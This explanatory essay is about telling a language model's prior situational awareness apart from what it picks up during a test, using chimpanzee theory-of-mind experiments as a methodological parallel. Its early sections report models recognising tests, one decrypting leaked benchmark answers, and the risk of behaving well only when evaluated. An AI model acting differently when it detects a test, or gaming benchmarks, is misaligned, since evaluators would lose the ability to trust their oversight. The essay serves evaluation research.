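# Separating what an AI model learns during a situational awareness test from what it already understood

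## Where a correct answer on a situational awareness test can come from

In artificial intelligence research, situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, together with its use of that knowledge. The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. A situationally aware model knows that it is such a program, knows roughly how companies train, test and release these programs, and can tell which of those stages it is in. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, add that the knowledge has to be self-locating. They give the example of Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He now knows some facts about Brad Pitt, but if the story mentions a medicine that Pitt must take every day, he will not look for it until it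 occurs to him that he might be Pitt. A model could likewise know many facts about safety tests and never connect them with the prompt it is given.

Researchers mostly test for situational awareness by asking the model questions. Most recent work has focused on evaluation awareness, the part of situational awareness that concerns recognising a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) shows a model the transcript of a conversation and asks whether it came from a test or from real use. Another of its twenty questions is whether somebody will use the output or evaluators will score it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of 400 questions about oversight, which ask, in effect, whether the model's developers are watching over the exchange.

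Situational awareness matters to safety evaluators because they use tests to predict what a model will do after release. Berglund and colleagues describe how that prediction could fail unnoticed. A model with bad aims could recognise a safety test, behave well during it, and behave differently once users have it. There are signs that recognising a test already affects behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) reports Anthropic's own figures for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, reviewers with access to the model's internal activity linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for the slightly earlier Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

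A safety test score can mislead in either direction, making a model look safer or less safe than it is in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. To correct for such gaps, an evaluator has to know what the model understood about its situation, and when. If the model worked out only halfway through that it was in a test, from hints that would never appear in real use, the score is a poor guide to what it understands elsewhere.

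### Weights, context and episodes

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that govern how it responds to any input. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed while the context changes. The context is the text available to the model, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and any files or web pages it has opened. An episode is one continuous run of the model, from an empty context to the end of the conversation or task. It can contain one or more trials, each of which is a single scored question or choice. By the twentieth trial of a long episode, the context may include the nineteen earlier trials and whatever the tester said about them.

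Language models learn from text in their context without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. A model given five made-up words with their meanings can use them for the rest of the conversation, but not in a new one.

Out-of-context reasoning instead uses facts that the model learned in training and that the prompt does not contain. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and requiring an immediate answer. The question doesn't give the year, 1989, so a model that correctly answers Camilo José Cela has presumably joined two separate facts internally. Evans's definition requires that the model not write out its steps. Situational awareness tests can allow written steps, because what matters is where the facts came from. A model that writes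 "benchmarks tend to look like this" before answering is still drawing on its training.

Prior understanding is knowledge the model gained in training and can apply without being given it again during the episode. Within-episode learning occurs when cues, examples or feedback during the episode enable the model to answer correctly. A correct answer looks the same whichever of them produced it.

### What can produce a correct answer

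A correct answer can come from training, which is the source testers usually hope to measure. Training text includes research papers, code and social media posts about how developers test models, so a model can already know a lot about tests before it takes one. Berglund and colleagues pointed out that such a model could pass a safety test the first time it took one, without examples or practice. To address this concern, Cam (2026) proposes in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them* that developers filter facts about specific tests and oversight methods out of the training text of potentially dangerous models. Cam acknowledges that the proposal so far rests mainly on conceptual argument.

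The test itself can also supply the answer, sometimes outright. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick experiment, which they call very tentative. They added one line to the top of a task, identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The drop shows that Fable 5.2 can use the information, but not whether it would have recognised the test without being told.

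Sometimes the model has to search for the fact it needs to answer correctly. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web, and its answers have leaked into papers, blog posts and code repositories. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. If someone had asked the model at the end of such a run whether it was in a test, it could have correctly said yes based on what it had found earlier in the run.

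More often, the test contains cues, features from which a model can read or guess the right answer. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) uses an existing classification to sort the reasons that models give for suspecting a test into four kinds: rigid formatting such as multiple choice, artificial inputs such as mock websites, a remembered benchmark, and reasoning about what the prompt is for. The smallest models in the study overwhelmingly cited formatting and artificial inputs. The four kinds do not divide neatly into knowledge from training and information from the test, because even the crudest formatting cue works only if the model has learned that tests tend to look like that.

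Still, one such association falls far short of understanding, and a tester can expose the difference by putting a real user's request into test format. Nayan and colleagues gave such prompts to Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. It scored above 0.9 on test prompts in benchmark format but near zero on real-use prompts in the same format, because it was sorting prompts by format.

A model can also learn a rule across trials if the tester marks each answer before asking the next question, or puts a few solved examples at the top of the prompt. It can then answer correctly without any idea of what a test is, by learning that "test" is the correct answer for long prompts with numbered options. Chimpanzees in some well-known experiments may similarly have learned during the sessions which choice brought food. The feedback can also be unintentional, such as when the tester asks "are you sure?" only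 after mistakes.

A correct answer can also come from luck or answer bias. Random guessing gets half of two-choice questions right on average, and a model that always gives the same answer is right whenever that answer happens to be correct. Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, so a model that always answered "test" would be right on 55% of them. To guard against this, they report AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. A model that always answers "test" scores 0.5, and one that separates the two kinds of transcript perfectly scores 1. The twelve models in their study scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

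These scores are well above chance. But the question itself mentions testing, which may suggest the idea to the model, and Li and colleagues concede that AUROC cancels out this effect only where it is about equal for test and real transcripts. AUROC also doesn't show whether a model that separates the transcripts well does so by understanding them or by reading cues.

### Two models with the same average

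An average can leave out a lot, as an example with invented figures shows. A tester asks a model 20 two-choice questions in one episode and tells it after each answer whether it was right. The tester removes cues from the prompts, balances the right answers between the two choices, and shuffles the questions for each session. Two models, A and B, go through many such sessions, each in a fresh episode.

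| Average share correct (invented) | Questions 1 to 4 | Questions 5 to 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 87.5% | 80% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Model A averages 2 right answers on the first 4 questions and 14 on the remaining 16. Model B averages 3.2 and 12.8. Both total 16 out of 20, so a report that gave only the total would make them look equally aware of their situation, even though A began at the level of a coin toss and only B knew the answers at the start.

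Correcting for guesses sharpens the contrast. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score *s* is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2*s* − 1. By that formula, B knew 60% of the answers throughout, while A knew none at first and then 75% on average. A tester who discarded the first four questions as a warm-up would rank A above B, which is the wrong order if the aim was to find out what the models understood beforehand.

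One session would not be enough to show any of this. A pure guesser gets at least three of the first four questions right about 31% of the time, and B would get two or fewer right about 18% of the time. Over 100 fresh episodes, though, each model gives 400 early answers. A would get about 200 right, give or take 10, and B about 320.

The example is tidier than real tests because the tester removed the cues. If the cues had stayed in, B's steady 80% could have come from a formatting cue that works as well on the first question as on the twentieth. The opening block also includes some feedback, since the tester has marked at least one answer before each of questions 2 to 4. Only a high score on question 1, taken over many fresh episodes, rules out learning from feedback, and even that does not rule out cue reading. A's curve is ambiguous too. The feedback may have taught A only a rule about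 the tester's prompts, or it may have shown A what the questions meant, so that A could use knowledge from training.

### Models and animals as subjects

Animal researchers could not run those 100 fresh episodes, because a chimpanzee remembers a problem it has already seen. A tester can return a language model to exactly the state it was in before the first question, thousands of times, as long as the developer doesn't change the weights and no stored memory carries over between episodes.

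Comparing copies of a model also helps. In the yoked design of animal learning research, two animals receive the same rewards, but only one controls them. A known weakness of this design is that the two animals are different individuals. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) applies it to two copies of one language model, which are identical when the experiment begins. Identical copies can still give different replies to the same prompt because models usually choose their words with some randomness, so *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) compares only repeated runs, not single replies.

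Despite these advantages, outside testers rarely know what text a language model was trained on, whereas an animal researcher can often say whether a subject has met a task before. A language model has processed more text than anyone could read. If that text included the test questions, or a paper describing them, the model had already encountered the test before the first trial of the first episode. Resetting the model doesn't help, because it restores the same weights, which were trained on the same unknown text. Evans admits a related problem with out-of-context reasoning, which is that researchers often cannot be sure whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or had memorised it.

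A tester might not know what to expect from a model even with a complete list of its training tasks. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the company's model o3 during a period of training that was meant to raise its capabilities and included no alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. Over that period, the share of alignment test runs in which o3 remarked that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

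Because much of a model's past is hidden, researchers can look at the same scores and disagree about what produced them. One view is that models mostly read cues in the test, so their scores would fall if testers removed the cues. Another is that models gain a real understanding of their situation in training, and the test only prompts them to use it. A third is that the distinction matters little for safety, because a model that works out mid-test that it is being tested can act on that knowledge as well as one that knew from the start.

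## The chimpanzee experiments that exposed learning during the test

Ape researchers had a similar disagreement for much of the 1990s, over whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. An animal has a theory of mind if it has concepts of mental states, such as seeing, wanting and knowing, and uses them to predict and explain what others do. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff raised the question in 1978. Heyes (1998) reviewed the evidence in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* and found none of it convincing.

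Her example of the concept involves two imaginary chimpanzees, Al and Bert. Al notices that it is daylight, that Bert's eyes are open, and that nothing stands between Bert and a predator. If Al has a theory of mind, he infers that Bert can see the predator, which explains to him why Bert runs away. If Al has no theory of mind, he may still have learned that chimpanzees in Bert's position tend to run. He would then also predict that Bert will run, but without any notion of seeing.

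Tests that reward correct choices add a second difficulty, because the animal can learn what to do as the test goes on. In Woodruff and Premack's 1979 experiment, chimpanzees watched someone put food in one of several containers out of their reach. A trainer then came in and searched whichever container the animal seemed to indicate. One trainer, dressed in green, gave the chimpanzee any food he found. With the other, dressed in white, the chimpanzee got a reward only if the trainer searched an empty container. After 120 trials, all four animals reliably indicated the container with food to the trainer in green and an empty one to the trainer in white. They may have been trying to mislead the trainer in white, but as Heyes points out, they may simply have learned which choice led to a reward with each trainer.

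### The knower and the guesser

Povinelli, Nelson and Boysen (1990), in *Inferences about guessing and knowing by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, tried to get around this problem by changing the task partway through. They tested four chimpanzees in two stages to find out whether chimpanzees understand that a person who has seen something knows about it.

Each trial of the first stage began with a chimpanzee, two trainers and four cups in a room. One trainer, the guesser, left. The other, the knower, hid food in one of the cups behind a screen, so the chimpanzee could see who hid the food but not where. After the guesser returned and the screen was removed, the knower pointed to the cup with the food, and the guesser pointed to one of the other three at random. The chimpanzee could search one cup and keep any food it found.

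The chimpanzees came to prefer the knower's cup, but accounts differ on how fast. Povinelli and colleagues wrote that the animals learned quickly, while Heyes says only two of the four did. McCreary, Jones and Kuhlmeier (2023) report in *Following the human point* that these animals needed more than 100 trials to show a statistically significant preference.

Even a strong preference for the knower would have proved little at this stage. The knower had hidden the food and stayed in the room throughout, so a chimpanzee could learn to follow whoever did either of those things without considering what either trainer had seen.

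The second, or transfer, stage removed both cues. A third trainer now hid the food while the knower and the guesser both stayed in the room. The knower watched, and the guesser stood beside him with a paper bag over his head. Then both pointed, as before. Over the 30 trials of this stage, each chimpanzee chose correctly about as often as it had in the last 50 trials of the first stage. Povinelli and colleagues concluded that the results fitted the hypothesis that chimpanzees can model what others see.

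But the chimpanzees still got food for choosing the knower's cup, so they could learn from every transfer trial. In 1994 Povinelli reanalyzed the data and found that they had chosen at chance level over about the first five transfer trials. The preference for the knower appeared only later, which suggests to Heyes that the chimpanzees had learned a new distinction during the test, between trainers with bags and trainers without. Povinelli and his colleagues later accepted that their knower-guesser experiments were not compelling evidence that chimpanzees connect seeing with knowing.

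The 30-trial average could have hidden those early guesses just as the 20-question total hid Model A's. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chimpanzee chose correctly on 75% of its last training trials. In the transfer stage its old rule stops working, so it guesses on the first five trials and gets 2.5 right on average. It then learns the rule about bags and gets 20 of the remaining 25 right. Its total is 22.5 out of 30, or 75%, the same as if it had understood the new situation from the start. A significance test on this total would correctly rule out guessing on every trial, since a pure guesser gets 22 or more right less than 1% of the time, but it would not show whether the chimpanzee guessed at the beginning.

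### Scoring only the first trial

The obvious remedy is first-trial analysis, which scores only an animal's first response to a new problem. The animal has had no feedback on the problem before that response, so rewards cannot have taught it the answer.

The tester also needs the right figure for chance. A chimpanzee that searched one of the four cups at random would find the food a quarter of the time. One that had learned to follow pointing, no matter who pointed, would find it half the time. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) describe another study from 1994, in which Povinelli and two other colleagues found that chimpanzees followed both trainers' pointing indiscriminately. A tester who took 25% as chance would credit such an animal with understanding who knew what, when it had understood only that pointing leads to food.

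The first trial provides very little data. Each animal can meet a new problem for the first time only once, so four chimpanzees give only four first choices. With a 50% chance of guessing correctly, four guessers would all be right one time in 16, or 6.3% of the time. Even if all four chimpanzees had chosen correctly, the result would not have reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

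A study of parrots had a more promising result but the same weakness. In *Transfer of physical understanding in a non-tool-using parrot*, van Horik and Emery (2016) gave four macaws and four caiques a choice of two strings. Each string pulled a tray of food towards the bird, but only one tray would fit through the gap in its path. In one version of the task, the trays were the same size and one gap was too narrow. In the other, the gaps were the same size and one tray was too wide. Each bird started with one version, learning by trial and error, and moved on to the other if it mastered the first.

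On the first trial of their first version, four of the eight birds chose correctly, the average expected from guessing. Six birds went on to the second version, and five of them got its first trial right. The rise from 50% to 83% may reflect a real improvement, but six guessing birds would make five or more correct choices 7 times in 64 (one-sided p ≈ 0.11). The result is still weak evidence that the birds had carried something over from the first version. If each had an 80% chance of choosing correctly, exactly five successes in six would be about four times as likely as if all were guessing.

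van Horik and Emery based their own significance test on something else, how soon each bird made seven correct choices in a row or nine out of ten. Four of the six birds reached that standard on the second version, and the group did significantly better than chance (p = 0.009). The larger number of trials gave the test more power, but most of those trials came after the bird had already found out whether its earlier choices were right.

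The number of animals needed depends on how likely each one is to choose correctly. The table assumes a choice between two options and a one-sided test at the 5% level. Its last column gives the chance of a significant result if every animal has an 80% chance of getting its first trial right.

| Animals tested | Correct first choices needed | Chance that guessers reach it | Chance that 80% choosers reach it |
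|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Even 4 is too few | – | – |
| 6 | 6 | 1.6% | 26% |
| 8 | 7 | 3.5% | 50% |
| 18 | 13 | 4.8% | 87% |

So a study with six capable animals would fail to detect their ability about three times in four. Few laboratories have 18 chimpanzees with the same training that have never seen the new problem, but 18 fresh episodes are easy to run with a language model.

Animal researchers can get more data by pooling the first few trials, as Povinelli did. Pooled trials are better evidence of failure than of success, because by the fifth trial an animal has had four chances to learn from the outcome. Feedback might therefore explain a good score, but not a chance-level one. If the four chimpanzees had really begun the transfer stage at 75% accuracy, they would have got 10 or fewer of their 20 pooled choices (five each) right only about 1.4% of the time.

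That figure assumes each choice is independent of the others, which is too generous. Animals fall into habits, such as always taking the option on the left. By a fairly loose standard (the same side in six or more trials), van Horik and Emery recorded a side bias in every one of their eight birds at some point in testing. An animal that always goes left will score about 50%, whatever it knows, if the correct option is on the left half the time. Chance performance at the start of transfer is therefore good evidence that the chimpanzees weren't yet using what the trainers had seen, but weaker evidence that they had no idea of it.

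### Begging from people who could not see

In *What Young Chimpanzees Know about Seeing*, Povinelli and Eddy (1996) used a simpler task that did not require the animals to work out what anyone knew. Groups of six or seven chimpanzees, aged five to six, could beg for food from one of two trainers. A human adult would judge that only one trainer could see the chimpanzee, and the chimpanzee got food if it begged in front of that trainer.

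In three conditions, both trainers had the same kind of object, so the chimpanzees could not succeed merely by avoiding it. One trainer wore a blindfold over his eyes while the other wore one over his mouth, or one had a bucket over his head while the other had one on his shoulder, or one held a screen in front of his face while the other held one on his shoulder. In the early trials of all three conditions, the chimpanzees showed no preference for the trainer who could see them.

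The chimpanzees preferred a trainer who was facing them to one who had turned his back, but other cues that people would find obvious made no difference at any point in the experiments. They begged as often from a trainer with closed eyes as from one with open eyes, and as often from one with his hands over his eyes as from one with his hands on his cheeks. When both trainers had their backs turned, the chimpanzees did not favour the one who was looking back over his shoulder.

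In one test, a trainer looked straight at the chimpanzee while another looked up and to the side. The chimpanzees often turned their heads to follow the second trainer's gaze, so they had evidently noticed where he was looking, but they still begged from the two trainers at random.

Performance improved over the series, and Povinelli and Eddy described a learning curve from Experiment 1 to Experiment 13. With the screens, for example, the chimpanzees began at chance but later, more often than not, chose the trainer who could see them. Povinelli and Eddy concluded that young chimpanzees probably do not understand how seeing relates to attention. On this reading, the animals had gradually learned which sights went with food, just as they had apparently learned about the paper bag.

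The begging results also mean that the transfer stage of the earlier experiment may have been a poor test of whether chimpanzees connect seeing with knowing. If chimpanzees do not at first treat a bucket over someone's head as blocking his view, they may not have treated a paper bag that way either. A chimpanzee could have understood that people who watch food being hidden know where it is, and still have guessed at first because it did not realise that the man with the bag over his head couldn't see.

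### When the animal learned, and what it learned

Heyes agreed that the begging results did not support the idea that chimpanzees understand seeing. But she argued that the results were only weak evidence against it, and that even perfect results would not have established it.

She asked her readers to imagine the best possible outcome. From the first trial, every chimpanzee begs from the trainer with the bucket on his shoulder and ignores the one with it over his head. It chooses a trainer with open eyes over one with closed eyes. It also prefers a trainer looking straight at it, whose irises appear as circles, to one glancing aside, whose irises appear as ellipses. Feedback during the experiment could not have produced these choices. But the animals might have arrived with a habit of begging from people whose eyes were visible, because it had brought them food before, or they might have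 been born with the tendency. Either would produce a perfect score from the first trial without the animal considering what anyone could see.

A tester can therefore infer something from a good first trial about when the animal acquired its ability, but very little about what the ability is. The same is true for language models. A tester using first-trial analysis would correctly conclude that Gemma 2 9B, the model that sorted prompts by their format, had prior knowledge, but that knowledge would be about formats.

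Heyes also argues that a chimpanzee that starts badly and improves may have had the concept of seeing before the experiment began. It may still have needed time to work out that the trainers were rewarding choices based on seeing, since many other things might have mattered, such as which trainer it was, where he stood or what he was holding. The chimpanzee may also not have bothered with the hard trials. Whether someone's eyes are open is a fine detail to notice, and Povinelli and Eddy mixed such trials with easier ones, so a chimpanzee could get plenty of food without making the effort.

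Heyes's explanations for the two patterns of results fit in a small table:

| | The animal has a concept of seeing | The animal has a rule about visible eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from the first trial | It already understood that people with visible eyes can see it | It learned the rule earlier in life, or was born with it |
| Improves during the test | It came to understand seeing during the test, or it already did and had to discover that the task called for it | It learned the rule during the test, or it already had the rule and had to get used to the procedure |

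First trials and learning curves help a tester choose between the rows but not between the columns, and the dispute was about the columns. Heyes writes that the two kinds of explanation differ over "what is known", not over whether or how the animal acquired the knowledge. The lower row also limits what a tester can conclude about timing, because each of its cells contains one explanation in which the animal learned the essential thing during the test and one in which it already had it.

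An animal may understand something and still fail to apply it. The parrots did something similar in a training task before their main test. Two trays stood side by side, with food plainly visible in only one and no gap in the way. Only five of the eight birds pulled the right string on the first trial, and one took 77 trials to master the task. The birds could presumably see the food, but they probably had to learn what the strings did and that they would get only one pull.

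People behave in similar ways. In *Seeing and Knowing*, Gagliardi, Kirkpatrick-Steger and colleagues (1995) gave adult humans a version of the knower-guesser task. One group learned to rely on a helper who had watched the food being hidden, and the other on a helper whose back had been turned. Both groups succeeded, even though the second group's helper should not have known where the food was. When the experimenters swapped the helpers' roles for a single trial, people's choices showed that they had been attending to different aspects of the helpers. Gagliardi and colleagues concluded that ordinary learning from outcomes explained many of the choices more readily than reasoning about what the helpers knew. Adult humans certainly understand that seeing leads to knowing, so if their choices can look like plain reward learning, similar choices by a chimpanzee are weak evidence that it lacks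 the concept.

Later work with chimpanzees also gives some support to Heyes's caution about negative results. McCreary and colleagues describe how researchers replaced the helpful, pointing humans with a contest over food between a chimpanzee and a dominant member of its group, who either knew or did not know where the food was. Chimpanzees handled the social side of this contest better. They compete for food in the wild and do not readily tell each other where it is, so a stranger pointing helpfully at a cup may have seemed odd to them. Apes also follow pointing less when the finger is close to an object on a small table between the human and the ape, the arrangement experimenters most often use with apes.

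The original conclusion of 1990 is still unsupported. The chimpanzees chose at chance when the paper bag first appeared, so they had not shown that they understood what the guesser could see, and their later success came after rewards that could have taught them a rule about bags. They had taken more than 100 trials to develop a preference for the knower in the first stage, but did so within 30 trials with the bag. An animal might well learn that fast because it understood seeing and only had to work out what the bag did, or because it already knew the routine and only had to pick up on one conspicuous new difference between the trainers.

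More trials of the same kind would not have shown whether the chimpanzees used a concept of seeing or a rule about eyes. In the begging task, too, the trainer who could see the animal was always the one with visible eyes, so both would have led to the same choice every time. A tester needs a situation in which they lead to different choices, and Heyes proposed an experiment with goggles to try to create one.

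## Transfer trials, unrewarded trials and the goggles test

A mental state always comes with some visible cue, so an animal that seems to respond to the state may be responding to the cue. Heyes therefore recommended testing animals with at least two sets of cues that have nothing in common except the mental state they go with.

In her notation, X and Y are two mental states, such as knowing and not knowing where the food is. During training, X goes with cue A and Y with cue B. In the transfer trials, the experimenter replaces the cues, so that X goes with C and Y with D. An animal that has learned only to choose A over B should now guess, but one that took A as a sign of knowing can still choose correctly if it also recognises C as a sign of knowing.

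| | Goes with X, knowing | Goes with Y, not knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the knower-guesser experiment | A: hid the food | B: left the room |
| Transfer with the paper bag | C: no bag | D: bag over the head |
| Transfer in Heyes's goggles design | C: one rim colour | D: the other rim colour |

This works only if A and C share no visible feature that could explain the choice by itself. The paper bag trials did not meet this condition. In both stages of the knower-guesser experiment, the knower had an unblocked straight line from their eyes to the hiding of the food, and the guesser did not. A chimpanzee could have chosen correctly in both stages by following a rule about unblocked lines.

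### Taking the lesson out of the trial

Chimpanzees also got food for correct choices in the bag trials, so one that followed the man without the bag and found food had a reason to follow him again.

On an unrewarded trial, which animal researchers call a probe trial, the outcome is the same whichever option the animal chooses. Usually no choice brings food. Heyes would also allow trials in which every choice brings food, because they reveal no more about which trainer was right. The animal can learn from these trials whether to expect food, but not which trainer to follow.

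Unrewarded trials also ease the shortage of data in first-trial analysis. With ten unrewarded trials each, four chimpanzees would provide 40 choices instead of four. If they were all guessing, they would get 26 or more right about 4% of the time. If each had an 80% chance of choosing correctly on every trial, they would do so about 99% of the time. These figures assume that the 40 choices are independent, which is optimistic because an animal may always go left.

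An animal may stop trying if it notices that a certain kind of trial is never rewarded. But if every choice is rewarded, it has no reason to choose carefully, and a lucky first choice can become a habit. Heyes planned to scatter occasional unrewarded trials among rewarded ones, but she still worried about the animals' motivation. If an animal preferred the correct trainer, that would be good evidence that it had brought some relevant knowledge to the trial. If it chose at chance, it might lack that knowledge or simply not care which trainer it chose.

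### The goggles design

In Heyes's experiment, each chimpanzee first finds out for itself what two pairs of goggles do. One pair is see-through and the other is opaque, but from the outside they differ only in rim colour, say red and blue. The see-through pair is red for half of the chimpanzees and blue for the other half. If chimpanzees simply liked red, half of them would favour the knower and half the guesser, so the preference would cancel out across the group.

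The chimpanzees never see anyone else wearing the goggles, so they cannot have noticed that people in red-rimmed goggles bump into things. Heyes also wanted to check that chimpanzees could tell the see-through goggles from the opaque ones only by rim colour. Experimenters would try to train other chimpanzees to distinguish a trainer in see-through goggles from one in opaque goggles with the same rim colour, and those chimpanzees should fail.

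The chimpanzee then goes through knower-guesser training, except that a third person hides the food. Once it reliably follows the trainer who stayed in the room, the experimenters mix in the unrewarded trials. In these trials, both trainers stay and wear goggles while the third person hides the food. The knower wears the see-through pair and the guesser wears the opaque pair. A chimpanzee with a concept of seeing can use its own experience of the two pairs to work out who saw where the food went. Heyes argued that if the chimpanzees preferred the knower, the only explanation would be that they credited him with having seen where the food was hidden.

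In case the chimpanzees showed no preference, Heyes proposed a second version that keeps the rewards and measures how fast the animals learn. It uses one trainer and two covered food wells. The trainer either watches someone hide food in one of the wells or has his back turned. He then puts his hand on the well with the food if he was watching, and on the empty one if he was not. The chimpanzee learns to choose the well he touches if he was watching, and the other well if he was not.

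The trainer then starts wearing goggles instead of turning his back. For the Direct group, he indicates the correct well when his goggles are see-through and the wrong one when they are opaque, which continues the earlier pattern. For the Reverse group, the rule is the opposite. Both groups receive feedback on every trial and have an equally complicated rule to learn. If the Direct group learns faster, feedback alone cannot explain the difference, so the animals must have brought an expectation about the goggles that helped one group and hindered the other. This design solves the motivation problem, but it requires two groups of chimpanzees, and a difference between group averages does not show which animals had the expectation.

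### Masks, boxes and a man behind a screen

Few researchers have tried anything like the goggles experiment with apes. *The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) describes an early attempt by Povinelli and a colleague, who used buckets with see-through or opaque visors and got a negative result. Human infants did better in a 2008 study by Meltzoff and Brooks, who gave 18-month-olds experience with a blindfold that was either opaque or secretly see-through. When an adult then put on a blindfold and turned towards an object, the infants who had experienced the see-through kind followed the adult's gaze more.

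Karg and colleagues tried a similar test on 25 chimpanzees, with face masks instead of blindfolds. Each chimpanzee spent eight minutes finding out whether it could see through a mask. The experimenter then held up what looked like the same mask and turned her face towards one of two cameras. Her mask was always opaque in this phase, so she could not cue the chimpanzee by behaving differently in the two conditions. She fed the chimpanzee between trials. The chimpanzees looked at the correct camera in about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had experienced. Karg and colleagues suggest that gaze following may be too quick and automatic in chimpanzees to reflect what they know about what the other individual can see.

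They then had 18 chimpanzees compete with an experimenter for food. She sat behind two boxes and pulled the food away if she could see the chimpanzee reaching into one. One box had an opaque lid. The other had a fly-screen lid, which the chimpanzee had been able to see through when it was open. Once closed, it looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, but the experimenter could still see through it. The chimpanzees chose the opaque box slightly but significantly more often than chance (p = 0.036). The preference was about the same size when an ordinary transparent lid replaced the screen, and it disappeared when the experimenter left the room.

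Karg and colleagues found only a small preference for the opaque box, about 56%, which over 24 trials is one or two more correct choices than guessing would give. These trials were also rewarded, since only the opaque box let the chimpanzee keep the food. Karg and colleagues checked for learning and found no improvement between the first and second sessions of 12 trials, or from the first trial to the last. If the chimpanzees had guessed in the first session and then chosen correctly 62% of the time in the second, the comparison between sessions would have detected the change roughly two times in three. It would probably have missed learning that took only a few trials, like the chimpanzees' apparent learning about the paper bag.

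In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) removed all rewards from the test. They tested 47 apes (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans). Each ape spent about five minutes with a white barrier on wheels while an experimenter moved objects and food behind it. The barrier was see-through at close range for 24 apes and opaque for the other 23. From a distance, the two barriers looked the same.

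After a brief reminder on the test day, every ape watched the same video. A person in an ape costume, called Kong, hid an object in one of two boxes while a man watched. The man then went behind the barrier, and Kong moved the object to the other box, took it out again and left with it. The man came back and reached towards a point between the boxes for six seconds, while an eye tracker recorded where the ape looked. The apes sipped juice throughout, wherever they looked, so the procedure could not teach them the right answer.

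An ape that thought the barrier was opaque should expect the man to search the first box, where he had last seen the object. An ape that thought it was see-through should expect him to know that the object was gone, and so have no reason to favour either box. Kano and colleagues compared how long each ape looked at the two boxes using the formula (*F* − *S*)/(*F* + *S*), where *F* is the time spent looking at the first box and *S* the time spent looking at the second. An ape that looked at the first box for two seconds and the second for one would score 0.33.

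The apes that had experienced the opaque barrier favoured the first box (p = 0.019), while the others showed no significant preference (p = 0.42). The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033). These figures come from only 30 of the 47 apes, because the other 17 looked at neither box during the six seconds. Kano and colleagues also recorded which box each ape looked at first, and the groups did not differ significantly on this measure (p = 0.46). They point out that looking time has given steadier results than first looks in similar studies. Still, 0.033 would not be significant if the 5% threshold were halved to allow for the two measures.

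Kano and colleagues did guard against some simpler explanations. Heyes had suggested that, in a similar study of infants, the group with see-through experience might have found the blindfold less distracting and so followed the object's movements better. Kano and colleagues checked where their apes looked during the earlier parts of the video and found no difference between the groups. They also got much the same result in the opaque condition as in their earlier ape study, although other researchers have had trouble reproducing this version of the test with humans. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024), a later experiment of this type, had a negative result.

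The evidence that apes can pass a goggles test is modest and comes from only some of the versions tried. The video study gives better evidence of when the apes learned what they used, because they got no feedback on where they looked. If the difference between the groups is real, it came from what they had learned about the barrier beforehand. Some of the apes had already watched a version of the video with a black barrier, but their results did not differ significantly from those of the others.

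### Seeing, or an unblocked line

It is much harder to establish what the apes had understood about the barrier. Henley and Povinelli (2020), in *Seeing Through &lt;seeing through&gt;*, object that the apes in the video study did not need a concept of seeing. An ape in the see-through group could learn that the barrier does not block the line between things on either side of it, and so infer that nothing blocked the line between the man and the boxes when he stepped behind it. An ape in the opaque group could infer that the barrier did block that line. If the apes also knew that people search for an object in the last place to which they had an unblocked line, they would look where Kano and colleagues found them looking. Henley and Povinelli list the premises in this reasoning, remove every one that mentions seeing, and argue that the rest still lead to the same prediction.

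They illustrate the point with an empty picture frame. An ape watches someone pass objects behind the frame and learns that it hides nothing. The experimenter then turns the frame edge-on, so that the ape can no longer see the opening. A man stands on one side of the frame, and a banana is on the other. The ape can work out that nothing lies between the man and the banana without thinking about what the man sees.

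Kano and colleagues had acknowledged much of this, but they noted that such an ape would still have to learn how the barrier affected its own view and then apply that to someone else. This is more than a rule about visible eyes, because the two groups of apes had different expectations even though the man in the video behaved identically for both.

Andrews (2005), in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, had already described a simpler way to pass the bucket version. A chimpanzee might discover that it cannot walk about or pick things up with the opaque bucket on, and conclude that a person wearing that bucket cannot do things such as hand over food either. Andrews compares this to eating a poisonous berry alone and getting sick, after which you could predict, without thinking about anyone's mind, that the berry would make others sick.

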